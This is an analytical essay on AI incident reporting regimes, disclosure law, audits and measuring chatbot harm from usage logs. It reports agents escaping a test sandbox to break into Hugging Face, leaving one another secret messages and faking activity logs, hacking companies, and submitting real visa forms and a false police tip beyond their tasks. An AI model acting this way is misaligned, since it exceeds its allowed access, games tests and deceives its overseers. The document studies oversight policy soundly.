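The FAA promises to overlook a pilot's mistake but may still act on the hazard. NASA removes the pilot's name and passes on the warning. A user who fears losing a chatbot wants the warning itself withheld, because it could lead to a restriction even if the user stays anonymous. An independent body for AI that passed on warnings of serious dangers would again expose all of the chatbot's users to that loss, but withholding them could leave other people at risk.

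Aviation organisations had airlines' names and aircraft makes and models removed from the early ASRS database before they would recommend the system to their members. The FAA notes that makes and models stayed out until 1995. Leaving them out made it harder to use the reports to call for the grounding of one type of aircraft, but also harder to find a fault specific to that type.

A database of AI harms could publish how often chatbots give dangerous advice without naming any product. This might persuade some users to report, and it would help researchers who want an overall rate. But it would not help a parent choose between two chatbots, and the database's staff would still have to decide how to respond to a report that lives are in immediate danger.

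Separating reporting from enforcement also has a drawback, even where it encourages reports. Wei and Heim cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report to regulators, especially if the regulators can act on what they learn. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public. Under this approach, a confidential channel could exist alongside a regulator's hotline.

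Collecting reports through several channels would also reduce reliance on users who want to protect a chatbot. Wei and Heim describe how American agencies learn about pesticide poisoning from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. For AI, relatives, doctors and teachers could report harms they notice, and most of them would lose nothing if a company restricted the chatbot. But near misses that a user never mentioned would stay hidden unless someone could find them in the provider's usage records.

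## Requiring companies to report incidents

*Mandatory reporting* is a legal duty to tell an authority about specified incidents. The duty usually falls on the company that makes or runs an AI system, which can report only what it knows. The share of harms that reach the authority is therefore a product of three others:

share reported = share the company knows about × share of those that the law covers × share of those that the company reports

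Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people and its provider learns of 300 cases. If the law requires the provider to report a tenth of those and it reports 90% of them, the regulator learns of 27. Perfect compliance would raise the number only to 30, while a law that covered half of the known cases would raise it to 135 at the same 90% reporting rate. Neither change would reveal the other 700 cases, some of which users may be hiding so they can keep the chatbot. Users might hide more if they expected the provider to pass every complaint to the regulator, much as some drivers with epilepsy tell their doctors less where doctors must report them.

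### Who has to report, and who sees the reports

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish |
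| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, from 2027 | 72 hours | No duty to publish |
| White House instruction of October 2026 | AI developers | Immediately | No public reports announced |

None of these schemes appears to have published a count of incidents so far.

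Article 73 covers systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on their type, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Reports under Article 73 go to national authorities, and those under Article 55 go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine them.

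Both articles concern "serious incidents". The Act defines these as events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues think this definition leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily consider serious.

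California's threshold is much higher. SB 53, whose text is in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
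2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

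A chatbot that encouraged one user's suicide would probably fall outside all four, unless a court regarded its behaviour as a loss of control.

Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident confidentially, through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES, the state's Office of Emergency Services, must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. Its yearly summary will cover only incidents it has reviewed, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, so even its total could omit a user's report. The statute also exempts individual reports from California's public records law.

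California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. Johnson (2025) notes that the public will not learn which models were involved in the incidents. Without the models' names, people outside the state government can't divide each model's incidents by how much it is used, so they can't use the summary to compare the models' safety.

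The RAISE Act and an Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 use essentially the same definition as California, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Fischer and Presta add that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its test environment. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would deal with reporting and independent evaluation, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

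In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the task force then asked a defence official, Emil Michael, to design a process for doing so. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. It asks companies to share information with the agencies, and it defines two terms:

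- A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
- A *control near miss* is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

These definitions cover far more than California's, but companies can ignore the guidance without breaking a law.

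### The Hugging Face breach

During an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. A rule requiring OpenAI to report what it knew would therefore have produced no report during those days.

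At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had found it arguable whether the attack had to be reported. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, mostly injury or damage on an enormous scale, so the attack could qualify only under the fourth, deception of the developer.

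The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. It was also unclear in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after the hearing, the evaluator METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

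That sequence supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the law. The law requires a report only if an agent deceived the company and catastrophic risk has risen, but the company may need a full investigation to learn whether either is true. Even then, the report needs to include little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

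OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all, because the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The notification still led an authority to ask for more information, whereas California's rules did not lead to such a request.

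OpenAI also let in outside investigators, on terms it negotiated. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it responded. Their report revealed a good deal about the agents but much less about what OpenAI knew and when.

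When KQED covered the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment. KQED warned that silence from the others did not mean nothing had happened. By the end of November, incidents involving Meta's and Google's models were public too. Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

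### Deadlines that start at discovery

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing. According to Hoefer, one model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, none of which the department processed.

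Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

A reporting deadline would have done little to shorten that two-month delay, because most of it passed before Anthropic discovered the incident. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and Anthropic took at most a couple of weeks from then to tell the police.

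According to Fischer and Presta, after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened that wait if the law covered the breach.

### What companies tell investors

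Companies listed on US stock exchanges have a separate duty to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested whether AI incidents appear in their filings. From 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they matched 307 to 21 listed companies. For each incident, they searched the company's current, quarterly and annual reports over the next 12 months.

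| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General warnings about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the harm in the incident. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read the relevant filings in full for 40 incidents and found no missed disclosures.

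The few substantive disclosures mostly involved large sums or formal legal action. They included losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business. Companies made substantive disclosures about 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 limited ones, too few to tell whether severity affects disclosure.

The study is good evidence that securities filings add almost nothing to the public record of individual incidents. It doesn't show that any company broke the law, because an incident can injure someone without mattering to investors in a very large firm. It also can't show how many incidents companies kept secret, because all 307 in the study were already in a public database. The study excluded private companies, which accounted for another 243 incidents.

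*Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), a study by other researchers that cites Chincholikar and Chawla's results, analysed 1,901 incidents from three incident databases. For each, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing.

That half is compatible with the smaller study's finding that 98% of incidents had no substantive disclosure, because the studies counted different things. Under the broader criterion, a general warning that chatbots may give false information covers a later incident in which one does. *Whose Risks Count?* found 33 incidents that companies had reported themselves, or 1.7%, close to the 1.3% in the smaller study.

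Companies now warn investors about more kinds of AI risk in their filings. The share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the filings covered 67% of system failures and only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies have more reason to warn investors about faults that could cost them money than about harm to the public.

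Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose adding AI risks to existing filings. They point to a 2023 rule that requires companies to report material cyberattacks within four days. A similar rule for AI could produce prompt, public reports that name the company. But if it too applied only to material incidents, it would miss most harms to individual users.

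### Designing a wider duty

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and identified seven choices that designers of such systems must make. Examining SB 53 in terms of these choices shows where reports can go missing.

| Dimension | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding companies accountable | Mainly informing the state, with penalties for failing to report |
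| Senders and recipients | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Developers and the public report to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
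| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulation | Review, possible sharing with other officials, and a yearly summary |

The reports also depend on who receives them. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports because a long list of incidents could make the regulator look bad. An agency without regulatory power has less reason to worry about this, but it can't punish a company for not reporting.

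GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers. Two of them would widen the reporting duty to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. These changes would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications.

Reports of near misses could also overwhelm an agency. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a brief notice at first, with details later, and letting companies report less urgent events periodically. They would require more burdensome disclosures only for the narrower categories.

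GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious events, more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent behind it, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Better tracing could have helped in Philadelphia. The police had the false tip from July, but they probably couldn't tell that an AI model had written it. If they had known, they could have alerted Anthropic months earlier.

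Developers would also have to plan how to fix failures, with someone checking that they did, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The remaining recommendation is to test safe harbours that encourage companies to report early and candidly. Companies might need them because, as Hoefer explains, a candid report describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The concern is a practical one, since California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach.

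A safe harbour could bar a regulator from imposing a fine based on a report the company filed promptly, while leaving victims free to sue over the harm. That would reduce the penalty for reporting honestly, but the company could still fear, as users who love its model might, that the report would lead the regulator to restrict the model.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

American rules on automated vehicles come much closer to producing a rate of harm. Mengesha and colleagues list vehicle crash filings among the few sources that show the amount of harm directly. California has required companies testing on its public roads to report every collision and the miles their vehicles drive.

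Suppose a company reports 20 crashes in 10 million miles. That is 2 crashes per million miles, with a range of about 1.2 to 3.1 from random variation alone. Analysts can calculate this rate without guessing how many people read about the crashes or chose to report them.

The rate is accurate only if the company knows about its crashes, and Ford discovered two fatal ones late. This is less of a problem for driverless taxis, which the operator can monitor constantly, than for driver-assistance systems in customers' cars. Comparing companies is also difficult if one drives mostly on quiet suburban streets and another in city traffic. Missing reports also distort comparisons with human drivers, since people often settle minor collisions without telling anyone.

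Chatbots and agents lack most of what makes this possible.

| | Driverless taxi | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to count | A collision | Harmful advice, whose effects may appear much later | An action such as deleting files or entering a system without permission |
| Likely witnesses | Passengers, other drivers and police | Often only the user | Sometimes the owner of the affected system |
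| Exposure | Miles | Users, messages or conversations | Tasks, hours or actions, with no agreed unit |
| Legal duty | Covers ordinary crashes | Covers few ordinary harms | Covers few ordinary failures |

Someone who hides a harmful conversation with an AI system may be its only witness, whereas a passenger who wants to protect a taxi company can't hide a collision from the other driver. Outsiders also rarely know how many people use a particular system or how many conversations they have with it, as Mengesha and colleagues observe.

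Incident reporting is more promising for agents, because their actions can leave logs that a company can search without asking users. Anthropic's scan of its test transcripts found unauthorised access at a rate of roughly 2 per 100,000. But the scan left out transcripts containing another case, and behaviour in cybersecurity tests may differ greatly from behaviour in ordinary use.

Some developers can't see such logs at all. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that developers of openly released models have trouble observing incidents because other people can run the models on their own machines. They recommend gathering reports from the whole supply chain, which would include businesses that build products on the models. This would help when a business runs the model, but not when a user runs it alone and wants to conceal what happened.

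### Does a duty reward companies for not looking?

A company that must report every incident it discovers can report fewer by looking for them less. For example, two companies' chatbots might each have 10 million conversations a year, 100 of which involve a reportable harm. If one company reviews 6 million conversations and finds 60 harms, while the other reviews 1 million and finds 10, and both obey the law, the more careful company will look six times as dangerous and have six times as many incidents to explain to regulators and lawyers.

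Arnold and Llerena describe a version of this problem in which a company must report only what it finds in a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by doing it badly or not at all. Matias and Zhang write that New York's RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting.

Reporting requirements do give AI companies an incentive not to look for incidents, but nobody appears to have measured how strongly companies respond to it. Companies also have reasons to look, since an undetected fault can drive away customers or lead to a much larger disaster. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, although no law clearly required it to.

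Regulators could remove part of the incentive by asking companies how many conversations they reviewed as well as how many harms they found. Both companies in the example would then report the same rate, 10 harms per million conversations reviewed. This works only if companies choose the conversations at random or in comparable ways, because a company could otherwise report a low rate by reviewing only low-risk conversations, such as requests for recipes.

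Lawmakers can also require companies to monitor their systems. Mengesha and colleagues describe EU rules that require providers of high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models to collect and analyse data after release, though the rules don't specify a method of analysis. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, but each developer writes its own plan and can make it undemanding.

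A fine for failing to monitor has to be large enough that, multiplied by the chance of being caught, it exceeds what a company saves by not looking. If investigating and reporting an incident would cost $2 million, and an auditor has a 10% chance of finding one that the company overlooked, the fine must exceed $20 million. At a 50% chance, it must exceed $4 million. SB 53 caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, which would be too little in this example even if the auditor found every incident.

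Audits raise the chance of discovering incidents. California's SB 53 would originally have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement in response to opposition, according to the California State Assembly. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies committed to audits in a White House accord in September 2026. The terms of an audit also matter, as the restrictions on the Hugging Face investigation show, because an auditor who can't choose which weeks to examine can't determine how much the company overlooked.

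Audits also depend on companies keeping their records. The federal guidance calls for companies to preserve evidence and maintain logs that nobody can secretly alter, which is sensible given that OpenAI's agents falsified some of their logs. If the law required such logs, a company that avoided looking for incidents this year could not rule out an auditor finding them next year.

Keeping more records could also change what users say. Some GPT-4o users censored themselves, and users of companion chatbots might do the same if they knew that inspectors could read their conversations. A company's log could then be complete but contain fewer of the conversations in which people are most likely to come to harm.

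## Measuring harm from usage records and independent access

A provider's *usage records* are its logs of what users asked and what the system did. They include conversations that nobody has reported. Cameras on fishing boats similarly record animals that the crew leaves out of the logbook. If a companion chatbot tells a woman to stop taking her medication and she keeps quiet to protect the chatbot, a random sample of the logs is as likely to include her conversation as one from a user who complained.

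### From logs to a rate

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often that chatbot tells people to give up prescribed medicine. The work has six steps:

1. *Define the event.* Researchers write a rule that different readers would apply in the same way, such as "the chatbot recommends stopping a prescribed drug without suggesting a doctor". The rule has to settle awkward cases, like a character in a story giving the advice.
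2. *Sample.* They draw conversations at random from everything in a chosen period.
3. *Classify.* A language model reads each conversation and flags those that seem to fit the rule.
4. *Check by hand.* People read some of the flagged conversations and some of the others, without knowing which are which.
5. *Correct for error.* Researchers use these checks to estimate how many flags were wrong and how many cases the model missed.
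6. *Divide by exposure.* They divide the corrected count by the number of conversations in the sample, or by the number in which the harm could have occurred.

The harm rate depends heavily on which conversations are counted as exposure. If the corrected count is 1,000 cases in a million conversations, the rate is 0.1%. If all 1,000 cases came from the 20,000 conversations about medicine, the rate among those is 5%, which is more useful to someone about to ask the chatbot about a prescription.

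The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many events the sample contains. With about 400 events, random variation alone gives a margin of error of roughly 10% either way. Finding 400 cases takes a sample of about 270,000 conversations if the event happens in 0.15% of them, and 40 million if it happens in one in 100,000. No survey could reach that many people, but a large provider has that many conversations on its servers, and a language model can read them.

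### Rare harms and false alarms

When a model reads the conversations, even a small error rate produces many false alarms if the harm is rare. As an invented example, suppose the harm occurs in 0.15% of conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.5% of harmless conversations (its specificity). A million conversations would produce the following results.

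| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 4,993 | 6,343 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 993,507 | 993,657 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.63% of conversations, over four times the true share, and only 21% of its flags are right. Researchers who know both error rates can recover the truth with a standard correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

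Here that is (0.00634 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.15%.

The correction is very sensitive to errors in specificity. If researchers assume a specificity of 99.5%, their corrected estimate will be 0.26% if the true specificity is 99.4%, and 0.04% if it is 99.6%. They would have to read about 19,000 harmless conversations to measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point.

Researchers can save effort by reading mostly flagged conversations. If they check 1,000 of the 6,343 flags and find 213 real cases, they can estimate that the flags contain about 1,350, give or take 160. The cases the classifier missed are harder to estimate, because checking 10,000 unflagged conversations would turn up only one or two on average. Even if researchers found none, there could still be about 300 among the million conversations. Reading more of the conversations that the classifier nearly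 flagged helps, since missed cases are more likely there.

### OpenAI's 0.15%

The prevalence in that example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues cite roughly 850 million weekly users for December 2025, so that rate would mean nearly 1.3 million people a week.

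OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures substantially, and that it has to tolerate false positives to catch enough real cases. It did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimate. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of users would give a higher figure than OpenAI's estimate even if nobody was suicidal, so OpenAI must have either used a detector with a lower false positive rate or corrected the count, but outsiders can't tell which.

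The weekly figure also doesn't show how many users are affected over a year. The share could range from 0.15%, if the same people were in crisis every week, to 7.8%, if different people were in crisis each week.

OpenAI has not updated the estimate in its later announcements on the subject. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new estimate of the share at risk. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Those conversations imitate high-risk situations, so the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

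### Estimating harmful responses about self-harm

The 0.15% underlies the estimate by Mengesha and colleagues of how often chatbots respond badly when Americans seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They had no logs to sample, so they reached their totals in three steps:

1. *Users.* ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. They filled the gaps with straight lines, took 18% as the American share, and scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%.
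2. *Relevant conversations.* They assumed that 0.15% of these users had one relevant conversation each week, and added up the weeks.
3. *Undesired responses.* They assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of relevant conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, based on OpenAI's results for successive models.

For January 2024, this gives about 34 million American users, 50,000 relevant conversations a week and 30,000 undesired responses. The yearly totals are below.

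| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Undesired responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

Total harm therefore rose while harm per relevant conversation fell to just over half its earlier level. To test how easily errors in the inputs could overturn this pattern, Mengesha and colleagues ran simulations in which each harm total could be off by a factor of two and each conversation total by a factor of 1.5. Use rose and harm per use fell in 59% of the simulations, both rose in 10%, and the rest were too close to call.

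The yearly totals don't show a sharp reversal in 2025. Calculated from the same inputs, undesired responses rise from 30,000 a week in January 2024 to about 150,000 in July 2025, then fall to about 30,000 by December, even though many more people were using chatbots by then. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a year.

The result rests on several assumptions:

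- OpenAI's figure from October 2025 applied in every week of both years, and to Americans as much as to other users.
- Each person at risk had one relevant conversation a week.
- Shares of web traffic matched shares of users, although some people use several chatbots.
- Other chatbots' users behaved like ChatGPT's, and other chatbots responded as ChatGPT did. This is doubtful for companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.
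- People used ChatGPT's default model.
- Chatbots failed as often in ordinary conversations as ChatGPT did in OpenAI's tests.

An error in the 0.15% figure would change both totals but not the ratio of 0.55, because the same percentage appears in the numerator and denominator in each year. If the true share were 0.05%, there would be a third as many relevant conversations and undesired responses. The ratio depends almost entirely on the 60%, 20% and 8% figures.

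Those percentages are the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". So the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high, perhaps by a lot.

The downward trend is better supported. In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of responses that fell short dropped from 23% to 9% between two versions of GPT-5, a cut of about 61%, and OpenAI estimated a 65% cut in real traffic. But clinicians who compared the newer version with GPT-4o found only 52% fewer undesired answers, whereas a drop from 60% to 8% is a cut of 87%. If the clinicians' figure applied from August 2025 onwards, there would have been about 5.2 million undesired responses that year, and harm per relevant conversation would have fallen to about 70% of its earlier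 level instead of 55%. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so part of the uncertainty is about what counts as a bad answer.

These totals and the AIID's two matching entries for 2024 don't show that fewer than one case in a million gets reported, because they count different events. Both entries concern people who died by suicide, while most of the 2.4 million undesired responses were presumably followed by no injury. A reporting rate needs the same kind of event in its numerator and denominator, such as deaths in the database divided by all deaths to which a chatbot contributed, but nobody knows the total number of such deaths.

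### What providers have found in their own logs

A provider can study real conversations directly. *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, introduced Anthropic's tool for doing this without showing staff the conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and drops groups that are too small, and another model describes each remaining group.

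In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this tool on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

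About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. In 0.048%, there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on one. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

Sharma and colleagues advise against treating these percentages as high-precision estimates. They report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If 1% of conversations were moderate and the model rated one in twenty of them severe, those errors alone would add 0.05 percentage points to the severe rate, most of the 0.076% reported. The screening step also missed a little over a tenth of the moderate and severe cases in a test.

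In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral judgement, often with signs of regret. Most users who adopted a false belief kept believing it, so they had nothing to conceal and no reason to complain. Researchers can find such cases by sampling conversations at random, but not by improving a reporting form.

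Sharma and colleagues also found that the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend came from the rated conversations, because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary logs long enough to compare rates a year apart. As with any evidence from volunteers, it could reflect a change in who gave ratings or why. More vulnerable people may have started giving ratings, or users may have had fewer simple malfunctions to complain about.

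Providers have also studied usage for other purposes. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people to learn how expertise affects the way people use it. A study like this can measure exposure, but not the rate of harm.

Methods for this work are still immature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It found broad agreement that AI systems in use should be monitored, but few validated methods for doing so. Practitioners complained of a lack of shared information about data and incidents, and had not settled how to divide the checking between people and software.

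### Who draws the sample

A provider that studies its own logs chooses the question, the sample and the findings it publishes. Outsiders can gain some of that control in several ways.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes how, in spring 2026, the company let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR, design studies of its logs. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote the questions, Anthropic used its software to answer them, and the teams received only categories and counts. Their agreements let them publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic, which could review the write-ups only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

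Anthropic still drew the samples and, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), left out business customers and anyone using the model through its programming interface. The samples therefore could not have included a case of a coding agent deleting a firm's customer records under a business contract. The Claude Code sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic also removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories in each study, mostly because they described ways to get around its safeguards. It withdrew one of Oxford's questions because the wording had probably produced misleading answers.

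None of the three studies was designed to measure a rate of harm, and the tool's written categories are a poor way to measure one. Anthropic warns that asking the tool to identify a problem in every conversation will produce one, however trivial, and that the descriptions tend to overstate safety issues. It recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. The tool also drops small groups to protect privacy, so a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in a sample of 250,000 and be left out of the results.

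The researchers couldn't read the conversations to catch such errors. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on the Claude conversations. People in WildChat use chatbots more casually than Claude's users do. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and hasn't decided whether it can expand the pilot.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may give researchers a way to get data without a company's invitation. It lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. A national regulator decides whether to approve each request. The company can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets.

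The DSA's rules for very large services apply only to those that the European Commission has designated. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, making it the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU (Slaughter and May), and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026).

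OpenAI has four months to comply, so nobody has yet tested the law on ChatGPT's logs. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*), so OpenAI could argue that a conversation about suicide has nothing to do with search. The law will probably not cover companion apps, because they are too small. Mengesha and colleagues put Character.AI, the largest, at 45 million monthly users worldwide in 2025.

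An independent auditor with legal powers could draw the sample itself. The provider would give the auditor a complete list of conversation numbers, without the contents. The auditor would then pick numbers at random, and the provider would have to produce those conversations. Because the provider would hand over the list before knowing which conversations the auditor would pick, it couldn't remove just the embarrassing ones afterwards.

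The provider could still leave conversations off the list. To test for this, the auditor could hold conversations with the system through ordinary accounts and check that they appear. If the provider had left out 5% of all conversations at random, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one of 100 planted conversations was missing. The planted conversations would have to resemble harmful ones, since those are what a dishonest provider would omit. An honest provider can have gaps too, as Anthropic did when it first scanned its cybersecurity tests.

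Such an audit would cost more than a company's own study but could still be affordable. If two people each read 5,000 conversations at ten minutes apiece, the reading would take about 1,700 hours and cost about $170,000 at $100 an hour. Building the secure system and negotiating access might well cost more than the reading. Trout and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors and suggest that insurers work with model providers to track how policyholders use AI. An insurer that has to pay for failures would have a financial reason to want an honest count. No auditor appears to have drawn its own sample of chatbot logs and published a rate of harm from it.

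Researchers can also bypass providers by asking users to donate their chat histories. Donors can share logs from several chatbots, answer questions about what happened afterwards and agree to let researchers see medical records. But someone who wants to protect a chatbot can refuse, or delete the worst conversation before donating the rest. Inviting people at random helps only if most accept. The format of the donation also matters because, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, anyone can fake a screenshot but nobody can doctor a public link to a conversation on a provider's site.

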